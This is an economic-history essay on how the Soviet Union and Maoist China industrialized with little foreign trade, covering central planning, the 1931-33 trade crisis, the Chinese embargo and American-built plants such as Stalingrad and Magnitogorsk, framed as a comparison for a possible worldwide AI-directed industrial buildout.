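# Soviet and Maoist industrialization with little foreign trade, and what it shows about a worldwide AI buildout

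## The Soviet and Chinese industrialization drives

The Soviet Union in the late 1920s and the People's Republic of China in the 1950s set out to turn farming countries into industrial powers within a few decades. In both countries a Communist party controlled nearly all large industry, directed it through central plans, and put steel, coal, electricity and machinery ahead of clothing and housing. Both leaderships also wanted industry that did not depend on foreign suppliers. Joseph Stalin, general secretary of the Soviet party from 1922, set the pace of the Soviet drive, and Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese party to power in 1949 and ruled until his death in 1976, set the pace of the Chinese one.

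Capital goods are the machines, equipment and structures used to produce other things, such as lathes and blast furnaces, while consumer goods are things like bread and shoes. The investment rate is the share of national output that goes into new capital goods instead of consumption. Raising it leaves people with less to consume now and, if the new plants work, lets the economy produce more later. Catch-up growth is growth by adopting techniques and machines that richer economies already have. A Soviet planner in 1928, for example, could order a steel mill like one already working in the United States. Frontier growth is growth by an economy that has no more advanced economy to copy or buy from, so American engineers who wanted a better mill had to invent it.

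Some researchers expect AI systems to direct the building of factories, power stations, chip plants and robots, which would then build more of the same, so that industry would grow far faster than any country's has so far. If this expansion were worldwide, it would have no outside supplier to sell it machines or materials that it could not yet make. The Soviet Union and China tried to industrialize fast while buying little abroad, so their histories are a natural place to look for the drawbacks of doing so. However, both countries were catching up with more advanced economies, whereas a worldwide expansion would be at the technological frontier.

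### The Soviet sequence, 1917–1941

Russia was the poorest of the European powers, but its income per head in 1913 was close to the world average. Harrison (2016), in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*, puts it just below $1,500 in 1990 prices, far above the level of most Indians and Chinese. The Bolsheviks, later called the Communists, took power in late 1917 and tried a command economy almost at once, nationalizing industry and seizing grain from the peasants. National output fell by two fifths in 1918, before the main battles of the civil war, and had not recovered when the fighting died down at the end of 1920.

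In March 1921 Lenin retreated to the New Economic Policy. The state kept large-scale industry, transport and banking. Peasants paid a tax and sold the rest of their harvest, and small private traders and workshops came back. The economy had largely recovered by the middle of the decade, but its weak point was trade between town and village. As the government invested more in new industrial projects, factories had less capacity to make the goods peasants wanted, and the state also held down the price it paid for grain, so peasants had little reason to sell. In 1928 Stalin and other leaders travelled to the Urals and Siberia to requisition grain, ending the New Economic Policy.

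The first five-year plan covered 1928 to 1932, although a party conference approved it only in April 1929. In 1930 the leadership adopted the slogan "the five-year plan in four years", and at the end of 1932 declared the plan complete after four years and three months. Over the same years officials forced peasants into collective farms, and famine followed. By 1936 the collectives had absorbed 90 per cent of family farms. The second plan ran from 1933 to 1937. The third began in 1938, and the German invasion of June 1941 cut it short.

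### The Chinese sequence, 1953–1970s

China's first five-year plan ran from 1953 to 1957. Its planners followed the Soviet model and relied on Soviet equipment and advisers. The Soviet Union had never had an industrial patron of this kind. Chinese party leaders expected to have a comprehensive industrial system after about three five-year plans.

Mao soon wanted to go faster. In January 1958 he told party committees above the county level to take up construction work themselves in fourteen fields, with industry and handicrafts listed first (Mao 1958). The Great Leap Forward started that year. Meyskens writes in *Mao's Third Front*, a history of the later inland programme, that the leadership meant the Leap to create a communist society and expand heavy industry rapidly, and that it brought economic depression and famine. In 1960, during this collapse, relations with Moscow broke down and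 the Soviet government withdrew its specialists. For the next few years Chinese leaders slowed the pace and put more money into the coastal regions and consumer goods.

The slower course ended in 1964. The United States was increasing its support for South Vietnam, and the Soviet Union had turned from patron into a second enemy. On 25 April the War Department of the General Staff (1964) asked the government to set up a special committee on guarding the economy against a surprise attack. On 12 August Mao called the request excellent and asked whether the committee had started work, in *Mao Zedong's Comments on the War Department's April 25 Report* (1964). A week later Li, Bo and Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, replied in *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself* (1964). The Third Front programme that followed placed heavy and defence industry in the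 mountains of central and western China, out of reach of an attack on the coast or the northern border. Between 1964 and 1980 it took nearly 40 per cent of the national construction budget and produced more than 1,000 industrial projects. In the early 1970s, while the programme was still running, China was on better terms with the United States and Japan and went back to buying complete plants abroad on a large scale.

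### How command planning worked

Harrison defines a command as an offer to buy that the seller cannot refuse. Governments learned to make such offers during the First World War, and the Soviet system made the practice permanent. The state owned the factories, set most prices too low for supply to meet demand, and decided who received the goods. Its three most important decisions were how much each branch of the economy should produce, who should get the materials, and how much of national output should go into investment.

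The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set the priorities, and the state planning commission, Gosplan, turned them into targets for each branch of the economy. Ministries passed the targets down to factories and bargained with managers over them. For the first plan, Gosplan proposed to double national income, treble the output of investment goods and still raise consumption per head by two thirds. The yearly targets were just as ambitious. Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, told industrial managers that they had promised to raise output by 31 to 32 per cent in 1930 and had achieved 25. The managers then pledged 45 per cent for 1931. Stalin (1933), in *The Results of the First Five-Year Plan*, put the actual increase for 1931 at 22 per cent. Even that figure comes from official statistics, which Western economists have generally declined to use.

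Stalin blamed the missed targets of 1930 on managers who, he said, had the resources but did not know how to use them. An official who doubted a target therefore risked being treated as disloyal. In 1931 Stalin called on the party to "thrash" people who talked about realistic plans, and Harrison concludes that the leadership used the plan less as a technical blueprint than as a means of mobilizing people and exposing the disloyal. Stalin did take some account of experience in the second plan, asking for growth of only 13 to 14 per cent a year because most output would now have to come from new factories whose workers had not yet mastered the equipment.

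Once Gosplan had a target, it had to check that there would be enough materials to meet it. For each important good, planners drew up a material balance, a sheet that set the sources (output, stocks, imports) against the uses (other industries, construction, the army, exports). As an illustration with made-up figures, a tonne of steel might take 1.5 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal might take 0.02 tonnes of steel in rails, cables and pit machinery. If the leadership wants 100 more tonnes of steel for machine building, the steelworks need 150 more tonnes of coal. The mines then need 3 more tonnes of steel, which takes another 4.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The corrections shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 103 tonnes of steel and 155 of coal. A clerk can work this out quickly for two goods, but with hundreds of goods, each used to make many others, every change in one target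 means that many balances have to be redone.

If a material balance showed a shortage, planners could raise the output target, take material from a less favoured user or import the difference. Leaders who wanted to save foreign currency relied mainly on the first two. Every branch of industry wanted more supplies, so factories could always find buyers and felt little pressure from their customers. In 1931 the minister for industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, proposed that managers buy their own supplies at a wholesale market with the money they earned from satisfied customers. Stalin and his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not want to give up control over who got what, and in early 1933 the Politburo dismissed Ordzhonikidze's advisers.

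The Soviet leadership also chose the investment rate, which in a market economy results from millions of separate decisions to save, borrow and build. Stalin (1928), in *Industrialisation of the country and the Right Deviation in the C.P.S.U.(B.)*, announced 1,650 million rubles for industrial construction in 1928–29, 330 million (a quarter) more than the year before, and conceded that such sums put every budget under strain. Erlich (1967), in *Development Strategy and Planning*, reports that gross investment rose from roughly 12 per cent of national product in 1928 to nearly 26 per cent in 1937, a level it had already reached by 1932. Among twelve other countries with usable records, only Canada had doubled its rate within a few years.

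Households could not undo the decision by spending more, because the shops held only what planners had chosen to make. The countryside could not easily undo it either, because collective farms had to deliver what the state required before their members shared the rest. Stalin openly acknowledged the choice in his 1933 speech, telling the party that half of the foreign currency spent on equipment for heavy industry could have bought cotton, wool, hides and rubber instead. People would have had more clothes and shoes, he said, but the country would have had no tractor or motor industry.

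Chinese planners adopted this system but soon criticized parts of it. In *On the Ten Major Relationships*, a speech given in April 1956, Mao (1956) complained that ministries in Beijing sent provincial departments orders every day and too many statistical forms. He blamed the Soviet Union for taking too much from its peasants at too low a price, and admitted that China had made a similar mistake by buying 7,000 million catties (3.5 million tonnes) too much grain after the floods of 1954. He also wanted a somewhat larger share of investment to go to farming and light industry, because a light-industry plant could earn back its cost in four years and pay for up to three more, leaving more money for heavy industry later. The published text may not match exactly what Mao said, since it was officially printed only after his death, and *Chairman Hua Edits Mao's Literary Heritage* (2009) treats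 the editing as a clue to the intentions of his successor, Hua Guofeng. Within two years of the speech, Mao had launched the Leap.

### What the leaders wanted

Stalin consistently argued that the Soviet Union was technically backward and surrounded by hostile states, and that without modern industry it could neither arm itself nor build socialism. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he told industrial managers in 1931, and he gave them ten years to catch up. In 1933 he said the first five-year plan was meant to make the country self-reliant and independent of world capitalism, chiefly by developing heavy industry, with machine building at its core. He argued that Britain, Germany and America had financed their heavy industry with foreign loans or plunder. Neither was available to the Soviet Union, so the money had to come from within the country.

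Historians disagree about whether Soviet planning aimed mainly at economic growth. Erlich wrote in 1967 that few Western economists would dispute that it had been "about growth". Kontorovich (2013), in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, argues that Western scholars dropped the military motive from their accounts, mostly without giving reasons, and put economic growth in its place. His best evidence is the 1927 party congress resolution on how to draw up the first plan. Its first directive was to give the most attention to the branches that would supply defence and keep the economy stable in a war. Investment, consumption and the growth rate came after it.

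Harrison also ranks power above welfare as a motive, though he adds that the war scares of the 1920s mostly did not reflect real threats and that the Bolsheviks believed in the foreign enemy whether or not they had evidence. The growth of the arms industry suggests how the two readings fit together. By Harrison's figures, it had 500 factories and institutes in 1928, 1,000 in 1936 and 2,000 in 1941, so the steepest expansion came after the first plan. In the first years, steel mills and machine works served both growth and defence, and a leader who wanted either would have built them. The motive matters more for judging the sacrifice, because a government that thinks it is preparing for war will accept cuts in consumption that one seeking prosperity would not.

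Stalin saw self-sufficiency as a response to danger. In 1928 he said it would have been unnecessary if Germany or France had also been under Communist rule, because the Soviet Union could then have traded raw materials and food for their machines and built up its own industry more slowly. China had a similar arrangement with Moscow in the 1950s, but its leaders still counted independence as an achievement. In *Report on the work of the Government*, his review of the first plan, Premier Zhou (1959) said that by 1957 China made 86 per cent of the steel products it needed and over 60 per cent of the machinery and equipment.

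Mao's aims in 1956 were close to Stalin's, but he differed on timing. He wanted heavy industry first, and he wanted the atom bomb so that China would not "be bullied". But he expected a decade or more of peace, so he proposed cutting military and administrative spending from 30 per cent of the state budget to about 20 and building factories with the difference. He argued that a larger economy would produce the bomb sooner. By 1964 he no longer counted on peace, and the Third Front put defence first.

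Both Stalin and Mao wanted independence, but they accepted foreign techniques while building new industry. In 1956 Mao told the party to learn whatever was good in every country's science and technology, but not to copy blindly. In 1928 Stalin listed farm exports among the foundations of industry because they paid for imported machinery. By his own account, the Soviet Union spent 1.5 billion rubles in foreign currency on equipment for heavy industry under the first five-year plan.

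## What a closed economy is, and how closed these two were

The Soviet Union bought large amounts of foreign machinery to become independent of other countries, so it is hard to say whether its economy was closed without defining "closed" more exactly.

### Four kinds of closure

Autarky means that an economy supplies itself with little or no foreign trade. It is a matter of degree, and a country can come close to it in one respect while depending on foreigners in another.

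An economy is closed to goods when it buys and sells little abroad compared with what it produces. The usual measure is the trade ratio, which is exports plus imports divided by national output. A country with a low ratio can still depend heavily on imports. If its imports were only 2 per cent of output but were all machines it could not make, it would be in serious trouble without them.

An economy is closed to machines when it makes nearly all of its own new equipment, measured here by the imported share of the equipment installed each year. It is closed to finance when it does not borrow abroad, so it has to pay for each year's imports with that year's exports or with gold. It is closed to knowledge when its engineers work without foreign designs, advisers, journals or sample machines. Closure to knowledge is the hardest kind to measure, because customs records don't show whether an engineer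 has taken apart a foreign machine and copied it.

A worldwide AI buildout would be closed in all four ways at once, because it would have no outside supplier. How closely the Soviet and Chinese cases resemble it depends on which of these ways each economy was closed in, and when.

Import substitution is a policy of making at home what a country used to buy abroad, and people often confuse it with autarky. Yanson (1934), a former head of the Soviet trading company in London, described the Soviet version for British readers in *Foreign Trade in the U.S.S.R.* The country first imported tractors, then machines for making tractors, then lathes and other machines for making those machines. Rozengol’ts (1934), the foreign trade commissar, reported in *Russia’s Economic Growth* that the Soviet Union had spent more than 225 million rubles on foreign tractors and only 75 to 80 million on equipment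 for the tractor plants that ended the need for them. Import substitution does not have to reduce total imports, because the government can use the savings to import other goods. Yanson expected imports to grow along with industry.

Some Soviet writers also distinguished independence from autarky. *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934* (Dohan 1976) cites articles from 1933 in which independence meant only that the country could reduce its dealings with the world economy and keep growing. By that standard, whether a country still imports does not determine whether it is independent.

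### Soviet trade after 1929

Soviet trade statistics of the time are in gold rubles, a unit for valuing goods at world prices. Ten gold rubles were worth a little more than a pound sterling. The first three columns below follow Yanson. The last two come from Rozengol’ts, one from the customs table he printed and the other from his text.

| Million gold rubles | Exports | Imports | Balance | Equipment imports, customs table | Equipment imports, Rozengol’ts's text |
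|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 924 | 881 | +43 | 270 | – |
| 1930 | 1,036 | 1,059 | −22 | – | – |
| 1931 | 811 | 1,106 | −295 | 596 | over 600 |
| 1932 | 564 | 699 | −135 | – | 270 |
| 1933 | 496 | 348 | +148 | 136 | about 60 |

Imports peaked in 1931, when exports had already dropped by more than a fifth, and the government covered the gap mostly with credit. The peak was close to the yearly average of 1,140 million that Yanson gives for the Russian Empire in 1909–13, but machines and factory equipment now made up about half of imports, compared with about a fifth before the war.

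The two equipment columns disagree, although they come from the same text. The customs table has separate rows for machines and accessories, farm machinery, and tractors. For 1931 the three rows add up to 596 million, close to Rozengol’ts's "over 600", while the largest row alone is 490 million. For 1933 they add up to 136 million, more than twice what he wrote. He did not explain the difference. He may have left out spare parts, or counted the orders placed that year instead of the machines delivered, but these are guesses. He was also arguing that the country could now do without imports, which gave him a reason to prefer the smaller number.

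Yanson's figures provide a rough check. He wrote that imports had much the same make-up in 1933 as in 1932. Equipment was 39 per cent of all imports in 1932, using Rozengol’ts's figure of 270 million. For 1933, the customs figure of 136 million again gives 39 per cent, whereas 60 million gives only 17 per cent. The customs figure is therefore more believable, and equipment imports probably fell by about three quarters in two years, not nine tenths. The 1931 peak is also uncertain, because Yanson's own list of machines, parts, tractors, vehicles and instruments adds up to 543 million, a tenth below the other two figures.

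The Soviet government first cut imports of materials for consumer goods. Between 1929 and 1931, imports of cotton, wool and leather fell from 241 million gold rubles to 86 million, while equipment imports more than doubled. The government could do this quickly because the state had held a monopoly on foreign trade since 1918. Every import needed a licence from the trade commissariat, which drew up a yearly import plan and checked it every month.

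Measured by trade in goods alone, the Soviet Union was already fairly closed in 1931. Western estimates put its exports at about 10 per cent of national income before the First World War, roughly 3 per cent around 1931, and about half a per cent in 1937. Yet in 1931 and 1932 it was the world's most important customer for machinery. Rozengol'ts claimed that it bought 17 per cent of nine leading countries' machinery exports in 1928–29 and 45 to 50 per cent in 1932, including 70 per cent of Germany's machine-tool exports. The share rose partly because other customers' orders collapsed, since Soviet equipment imports in 1932 were already well below their peak.

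### Why the imported share of investment is hard to calculate

Rozengol'ts wrote that the country had invested 50 billion rubles in basic industry under the first plan and had imported almost 2 billion rubles' worth of equipment. The imports equaled only about 4 per cent of the investment, which makes them look almost unnecessary. He estimated that at the same rate, the 133 billion rubles of investment in the second plan would require more than 5 billion of imports.

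Dividing 2 billion by 50 billion mixes two kinds of ruble. Dohan explains that the gold rubles in the trade statistics are world prices converted at the official parity. The 50 billion are domestic rubles, which paid for bricks, wages and machines at Soviet prices that had risen sharply. If, to use made-up numbers, a lathe costing 1,000 gold rubles abroad would have cost 3,000 domestic rubles to make at home, the 2 billion of imports would be worth about 6 billion at Soviet prices, or 12 per cent of investment. Investment also includes buildings, which aren't imported. If equipment were a third of investment, imports would make up over a third of the equipment.

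No single conversion rate would correct the calculation. Soviet factories were learning to make machines more cheaply, and by one estimate that Dohan cites, the real cost of producing machinery fell by about 68 per cent between 1927/28 and 1932. Some machines, such as the giant turbines that an American firm built to order for the Dnieper power station, had no Soviet price because no Soviet factory could make them. The 4 per cent figure is probably well below the true share.

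### The crisis of 1931–1933

In the late 1920s the Soviet Union paid for machines mainly with grain, timber, oil and furs. Their prices fell further than the prices of machines, which worsened the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Sanchez-Sibony's *Depression Stalinism* (2014) dates part of this fall to before the Wall Street crash. Tractors and better transport had allowed new land in Argentina and Australia to supply grain to the world market, so grain exporters felt the Depression first.

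Dohan measures the damage as lost import capacity. He multiplies the value of a year's exports, at 1927/28 prices, by the percentage fall in the terms of trade. In a hypothetical year with exports of 800 million rubles at those prices and a 30 per cent fall in the terms of trade, the same exports would buy 240 million rubles' worth less abroad. Soviet timber earnings fell from 170 million gold rubles in 1930 to 78 million in 1932, and oil earnings fell from 157 million to 105 million.

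Other governments were also shutting out Soviet goods, often arguing that the state was selling them below cost. In October 1930, France and Belgium began requiring special licences for several Soviet products. Over the following months, the United States temporarily banned Soviet timber, matches, manganese and coal, among other goods, and Romania, Canada, Yugoslavia, Hungary and Austria introduced their own restrictions.

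The Soviet government had bought its machines on short-term credit, so the bills came due just as earnings fell. Official figures put the foreign debt at 1,400 million rubles at the end of 1931. Dohan, following the economist E. M. Shenkman, counts about 1,000 million of this as real debt and the rest as commitments, such as orders for machines that had not arrived. Even the smaller sum exceeded a year's exports. Credit was also expensive. Western suppliers sold their Soviet promissory notes at a discount, and the discount rate reached 27 per cent on notes from the Soviet trading company in New York. Many suppliers charged higher prices to cover the loss.

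The Soviet government had about 625 million rubles of foreign debt due in 1933, roughly half of it to Germany, while exports that year brought in 496 million. It cut imports to half the 1932 level, but the trade surplus covered only about a quarter of the amount due. Historians are still unsure how it found the rest. Dohan lists shipments of precious metals, shops that sold goods for foreign currency, sales of exports held in foreign warehouses, and the devaluation of the pound and the dollar, which made some debts cheaper to repay. By the end of 1933, according to Yanson, the government had paid off about 1,000 million gold rubles in two years and still owed a little more than 450 million.

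### Was the closing chosen?

The older view is that Soviet leaders meant to close the economy all along and bought foreign machines so that they could later stop buying them. The CIA's *The Recent Record in Soviet Economic Growth*, a Cold War assessment, put it in almost those words. There is support for this view in Soviet texts. Lenin said in December 1920 that the sooner the country bought the machines it needed, the better its chances of economic independence. Rozengol’ts presented the fall in imports as the success of a plan, and added that it "could not have occurred of itself" without Stalin.

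Dohan argues that Soviet planners did not foresee the collapse of trade and could not control its causes. Many Soviet economists had expected total imports to rise even as the country stopped importing some items. In 1932 planners attributed the import cuts to falling exports and the need to repay credits. Until 1935 most Soviet analysts denied that the new factories were meant to reduce imports overall. On 24 February 1933 the government banned imports of many types of machine that were on its own import list for that year, which suggests it had wanted them. Dohan also finds that the Soviet books behind the older view mostly date from after 1931, or became prominent only then. By 1938 a leading Soviet writer on trade was denying that the world crisis had caused the decline, an explanation by then associated with Trotsky.

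Yanson's account, published in the same year as Rozengol'ts's, supports Dohan. He wrote that falling exports had forced the government to cut imports to pay its debts on time. Both officials were trying to please an audience, since Rozengol'ts was celebrating a party congress and Yanson wanted British firms to offer longer credits. Yanson's statistics are harder to dismiss. Through 1932, Soviet trade shrank more slowly than that of other countries. That year the exports of ninety other countries were worth 38 per cent of their 1929 value, while Soviet exports were still at 61 per cent and Soviet imports at 79. By 1933 Soviet imports had fallen to 40 per cent, about where the other countries' imports had been a year earlier.

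*Depression Stalinism* revives a similar argument from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that the breakdown of the world economy had pushed a reluctant Russia towards self-sufficiency. Sanchez-Sibony also uses Moscow archives in *Capitalism's Fellow Traveler* (2014) to argue that from 1944 to 1958 the Soviet Union sought trade with the capitalist world much as other countries did, and that it had never been autarkic by political choice.

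Soviet leaders still had a choice in 1932. Most countries defaulted on their loans after 1929 and the Soviet Union did not, according to a review of Sanchez-Sibony's work published on H-Soz-Kult, a website for historians. Soviet leaders could have defaulted too and kept more of their export earnings for machines, though suppliers would probably have demanded cash from then on. They chose to pay, which meant cutting imports and exporting large amounts of grain while people went hungry.

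The case that the Soviet economy was forced to close is weakest for the years after 1933. The discount rate on Soviet notes in New York fell to 10 per cent by February 1934, and Germany and Czechoslovakia offered long-term loans at low interest in 1934 and 1935. Trade still stayed low. Rozengol’ts had said that better credit terms might lead to more imports, but by 1937 a Soviet trade journal was calling for an end to imports of non-ferrous metals. Dohan acknowledges that economists disagree about whether a planned economy of this type would have traded less in any case, and he declines to estimate how much it would have traded without the crisis. The evidence is strong that the crisis forced the timing and depth of the cut in 1932 and 1933, but much weaker that it kept trade low in 1937, when Soviet leaders made little use of the better terms available.

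### China under embargo

China's trade ratio was higher than the Soviet Union's but also fell. Official Chinese figures imply that exports and imports together came to about 12 per cent of national output in 1955, 10 per cent in 1957, 7 per cent in 1965, 6 per cent in 1968 and 5 per cent in 1970. As with the gold ruble, the government converted foreign prices into yuan at a rate it set. If that rate overvalued the yuan, the true ratios were higher.

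Foreign governments closed part of the world market to China from the start. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States banned nearly all trade with China, and in May 1951 the United Nations General Assembly asked members to stop selling China arms and strategic materials. American allies then banned the sale of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. The American ban lasted until 1971.

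Chinese trade more than doubled between 1950 and 1955 by official figures, despite the Western embargo. But China could buy advanced machinery from hardly anyone outside the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union accounted for over half of its trade in 1955. China therefore had a single main supplier when relations with Moscow broke down. Trade fell from about 15 billion yuan in 1959 to about 8 billion in 1962. The famine also contributed to the fall, since China paid for imports largely with farm products. Trade with Japan and Western Europe later filled part of the gap, so the embargo mattered less in the 1960s than it had at first.

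The four test cases differ on each kind of closure. The table shows only exports, as a share of output, so that the Soviet and Chinese figures are comparable. All the figures are approximate.

| | USSR 1931 | USSR 1937 | China 1955 | China 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (exports as share of output) | About 3% | About 0.5% | About 5% | About 3% |
| Machines | Open, at the peak of equipment imports | Mostly closed | Open to the Soviet bloc | Mostly closed |
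| Finance | Open, with heavy short-term debt | Mostly closed | Open to Soviet loans | Closed, with Soviet loans repaid |
| Knowledge | Open, with foreign engineers and designs | Partly closed, with much copying | Open to Soviet designs and advisers | Mostly closed, with copying of older designs |

China in 1968 had about the same trade ratio as the Soviet Union in 1931, but the Soviet Union was filling its factories with new foreign equipment and China was not. The Soviet Union in 1937 came closest to autarky in goods. A single year's trade figures also leave out earlier imports. Soviet factories in 1937 were still running machines ordered from abroad in 1930 and 1931, and Chinese engineers in 1968 were still working from drawings that Soviet advisers had brought a decade earlier.

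## American plants and engineers in the Soviet first plan

In 1930 and 1931 the Soviet Union bought whole factories from abroad, including the drawings, the machines and the services of engineers who could assemble them. During the 1920s the government had let some foreign companies run their own plants on Soviet territory, under agreements called concessions. Under the first five-year plan it turned to technical assistance contracts, in which a foreign firm earned a fee for supplying designs, supervision and training for a plant that the Soviet state owned and ran. When the contract ended, the firm left and the state kept the plant, along with whatever its engineers had learned.

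### How the government bought a factory

In the United States the buyer was usually Amtorg, the American Trading Corporation, a New York company that acted for the Soviet government. The United States did not recognize that government until 1933, so Amtorg also served as its trade office. Saul Bron, who headed Amtorg from 1927 to 1930, signed contracts with many leading American firms, according to Melnikova-Raich (2011). Soviet commissions of five to ten engineers and economists toured American works before choosing. John Carmody, an American engineer and editor who toured Soviet building sites in 1931, recalled in his memoir, *An American Inspection Tour of the Soviet First Five Year Plan, 1931* (Carmody 2021), that Ford's works at Dearborn, near Detroit, had so impressed one commission that it hired their architect.

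After signing a contract, the foreign firm drew up plans for the buildings and machine layout, often with Soviet engineers working in the same office. Soviet buyers ordered the equipment from dozens of makers. Foreign engineers then went to the site to direct construction and start the machines, while Soviet engineers and foremen trained in foreign factories. Soviet design offices reused the drawings for the next plant. When the government thought its own people could manage, or when it ran short of foreign currency, it dismissed the foreigners.

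The Dearborn architect was Albert Kahn, whose Detroit firm was the best-known designer of factories in the United States. By the firm's account, Soviet engineers walked into its office in 1928 with an order for a $40 million tractor plant and an outline of further buildings worth $2 billion. In early 1930 the firm became consulting architect to the Soviet government. Kahn's brother Moritz took about 25 specialists to Moscow to set up a state design bureau, which soon employed far more people than the firm's Detroit office, which had roughly 400.

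Sutton (1971), in *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development 1930 to 1945*, the most detailed survey of such contracts, points out that $2 billion was two and a half times the value of all the work Kahn's firm did in the United States before 1939. But the $2 billion outline covered planned work. G. K. Scrymgeour, the Kahn engineer who ran the bureau, wrote that by the end of the second year it had 3,000 designers and had completed designs for buildings costing 417 million rubles. That would be about a tenth of $2 billion if those were gold rubles, but they were probably domestic rubles, which bought less.

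Kahn's staff also taught night classes at the bureau because, they said, many of the draftsmen seemed never to have held a pencil. In late 1930, nine of the firm's engineers told the American consulate in Riga that they worked alongside 300 Russians in one Moscow building. Most of the nine thought that only four or five of the 300 were real engineers. These foreigners' opinions may be unfair. But the bureau had a single client, so a design for one type of factory could be reused for every later factory of that type.

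### The Stalingrad tractor plant

In July 1927 the Soviet government approved a plant at Stalingrad, on the Volga, to make 10,000 tractors a year. A Soviet institute drew the first design for the plant without foreign help. In December 1928 the planners raised the target to 40,000 a year and decided to bring in foreign designers. The tractor was a wheeled model of 15 to 30 horsepower from the American company International Harvester.

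No American firm would design the whole plant, so the Soviet side divided the work. Kahn's firm designed the buildings of the main shops and calculated how much power and fuel they would need. R. Smith designed the forge, Frank D. Chase the foundry, and other firms the stamping and heat-treatment shops. Soviet engineers went to the United States and helped design the forge and the foundry. The American firms changed the Soviet plan considerably. By Sutton's figures, they cut the forge shop from 12,600 square metres to 7,200 and its workforce from 655 to 335. These savings came from knowing how to lay out a forge, which would not appear in a list of imported machines.

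Sources give three very different prices for the plant, probably because they measure different things. JTA's *Soviet Commissions Detroit Jewish Architect to Design $4,000,000 Tractor Factories*, a news report on Kahn's commission, put the cost of six or seven buildings at $4 million. The $40 million that Kahn's firm later mentioned was apparently for the complete works. Rozengol’ts, the trade commissar, put the foreign currency spent on the plant at 35 million gold rubles, or about $18 million.

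In July 1929 the Politburo moved the tractor plant's opening forward from the end of 1931 to the end of 1930. In November, before the walls were up, it raised the target again, to 50,000 tractors a year. The American engineers said they could not guarantee the main shops on this schedule. Managers at the Soviet building contractor also objected, and the deputy director lost his post as a suspected wrecker. An organization set up for the plant took over the job, with the American engineer John Calder in charge of construction. Calder and his assistants gave orders instead of advice. Kahn had recommended Calder because he had put up the steel frames at Dearborn.

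The buildings went up quickly. Workers finished the steel frame on 23 December 1929 and had the roof and walls on by mid-February. A Soviet industrial newspaper, celebrating a record, reported that the foundry had taken 191 days against an American estimate of 375. Carmody, who had no such reason to flatter the plant, also wrote that the buildings were ready for machinery three months early.

The buildings were ready before the machinery. On 1 May 1930 the plant had about a quarter of the equipment it needed. Managers wanted tractors in time for the party congress that summer, so workers began making parts by hand with files, but they gave up after four tractors. The plant officially opened in June 1930. That December, a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that 200 highly paid American specialists had nothing to do, and quoted the deputy director admitting that the management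 had not been prepared.

Most of the trouble after the opening came from things the contracts did not cover. The tractors required 260 different shapes and sizes of metal, and the nearby steelworks agreed to make 103 of them. The steel it made was so uneven that the tractor plant's director feared it would break the stamping presses. The repair shops neglected the machines because they were busy making tractor parts. About 80 per cent of the workers had less than a year's experience in industry, and 3,000 machines suffered 6,000 breakdowns in eight months. An American who had spent years at Ford estimated that the assembly line moved for only about a third of working hours.

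Training lagged too. The plan was to send 82 people to American factories, but only 36 went, and most were due back in 1931, a year after the plant opened. Nearly all of them studied machining, assembly or toolmaking. One studied casting and one forging, and the foundry and forge later scrapped the most parts. An American foreman named McLean showed how much one skilled person could help the foundry. He had been standing idle until a new shop chief put him to work. Afterwards the foundry's scrap rate fell from 65–75 per cent to 10–19 per cent.

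In 1931 the plant made 59 per cent of the tractors planned. In 1932 its total output rose by 66 per cent but reached only 72 per cent of the plan. In April 1932 its managers reported a rate of 144 tractors a day, the design capacity, which would give about 40,000 in a year of 280 working days. The shortfall for the year suggests they could not keep up that rate. The cost of a tractor fell from 4,320 rubles to 3,453, but according to the plant's own annual report, the equipment was so worn that it was hard to believe it had run for less than two years.

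The number of foreigners at the plant fell from about 300 in the spring of 1930 to 147 at the start of 1933. Sutton counts 570 Americans and 50 Germans, perhaps because he includes everyone who came at any time. The plant had its first good month roughly two years after it opened. The foreign engineers could speed up construction much more than they could speed up training a workforce and getting decent steel. By the beginning of the Second World War, the tractor plants that Kahn's firm had designed were making tanks, according to Melnikova-Raich (2010).

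### Gorky, Magnitogorsk and the Dnieper dam

The car plant at Nizhny Novgorod, a Volga city renamed Gorky in 1932, partly solved its training problem by starting with assembly. *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, an American Heritage article from the Gorbachev years, describes the May 1929 contract in which the Ford Motor Company agreed to supply plans and equipment for making 100,000 Model A cars and trucks a year. The Austin Company of Cleveland supervised construction of the factory and a town for its workers. From February 1930, workers in Nizhny Novgorod assembled vehicles from imported parts, and Soviet and Ford foremen visited each other's plants. When the main factory started in January 1932, some of its staff had nearly two years of practice.

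Ford lost money on paper because the Soviet side bought fewer than half the vehicles it had promised to buy. But Ford was about to replace the Model A with a new car and engine, and the deal let it sell $3 million of production equipment that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Soviet Union was therefore buying proven designs that were a few years behind Detroit's latest but still far ahead of anything it could make.

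Magnitogorsk, a steel city in the southern Urals, was harder to copy from an American model. Its planners wanted something like the works at Gary, Indiana, with eight blast furnaces of 1,500 tons each. Arthur G. McKee & Company of Cleveland was the main foreign contractor. The American firm Koppers built the coke plant, a German firm built the rolling mill, and Soviet organizations handled the open-hearth furnaces, the water supply and the railways. In 1931 Carmody met Ray Stack, McKee's acting chief at the site, in Moscow. Stack was fed up and on his way home to Duluth.

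The Magnitogorsk workers got better with practice, as the workers at Stalingrad did. John Scott, an American welder who worked there for years, said that a blooming mill, which squeezes large ingots into bars, broke down constantly in 1934 but by 1935 could roll all the steel the furnaces produced. Soviet engineers took over most of the responsibility in 1936 and 1937. Scott estimated in 1938 that the regional scheme, which tied Urals ore to Siberian coal, was producing about 45 per cent of what its planners had projected. Even so, American Heritage reports, Magnitogorsk was making more pig iron than Czechoslovakia, Italy and Poland combined.

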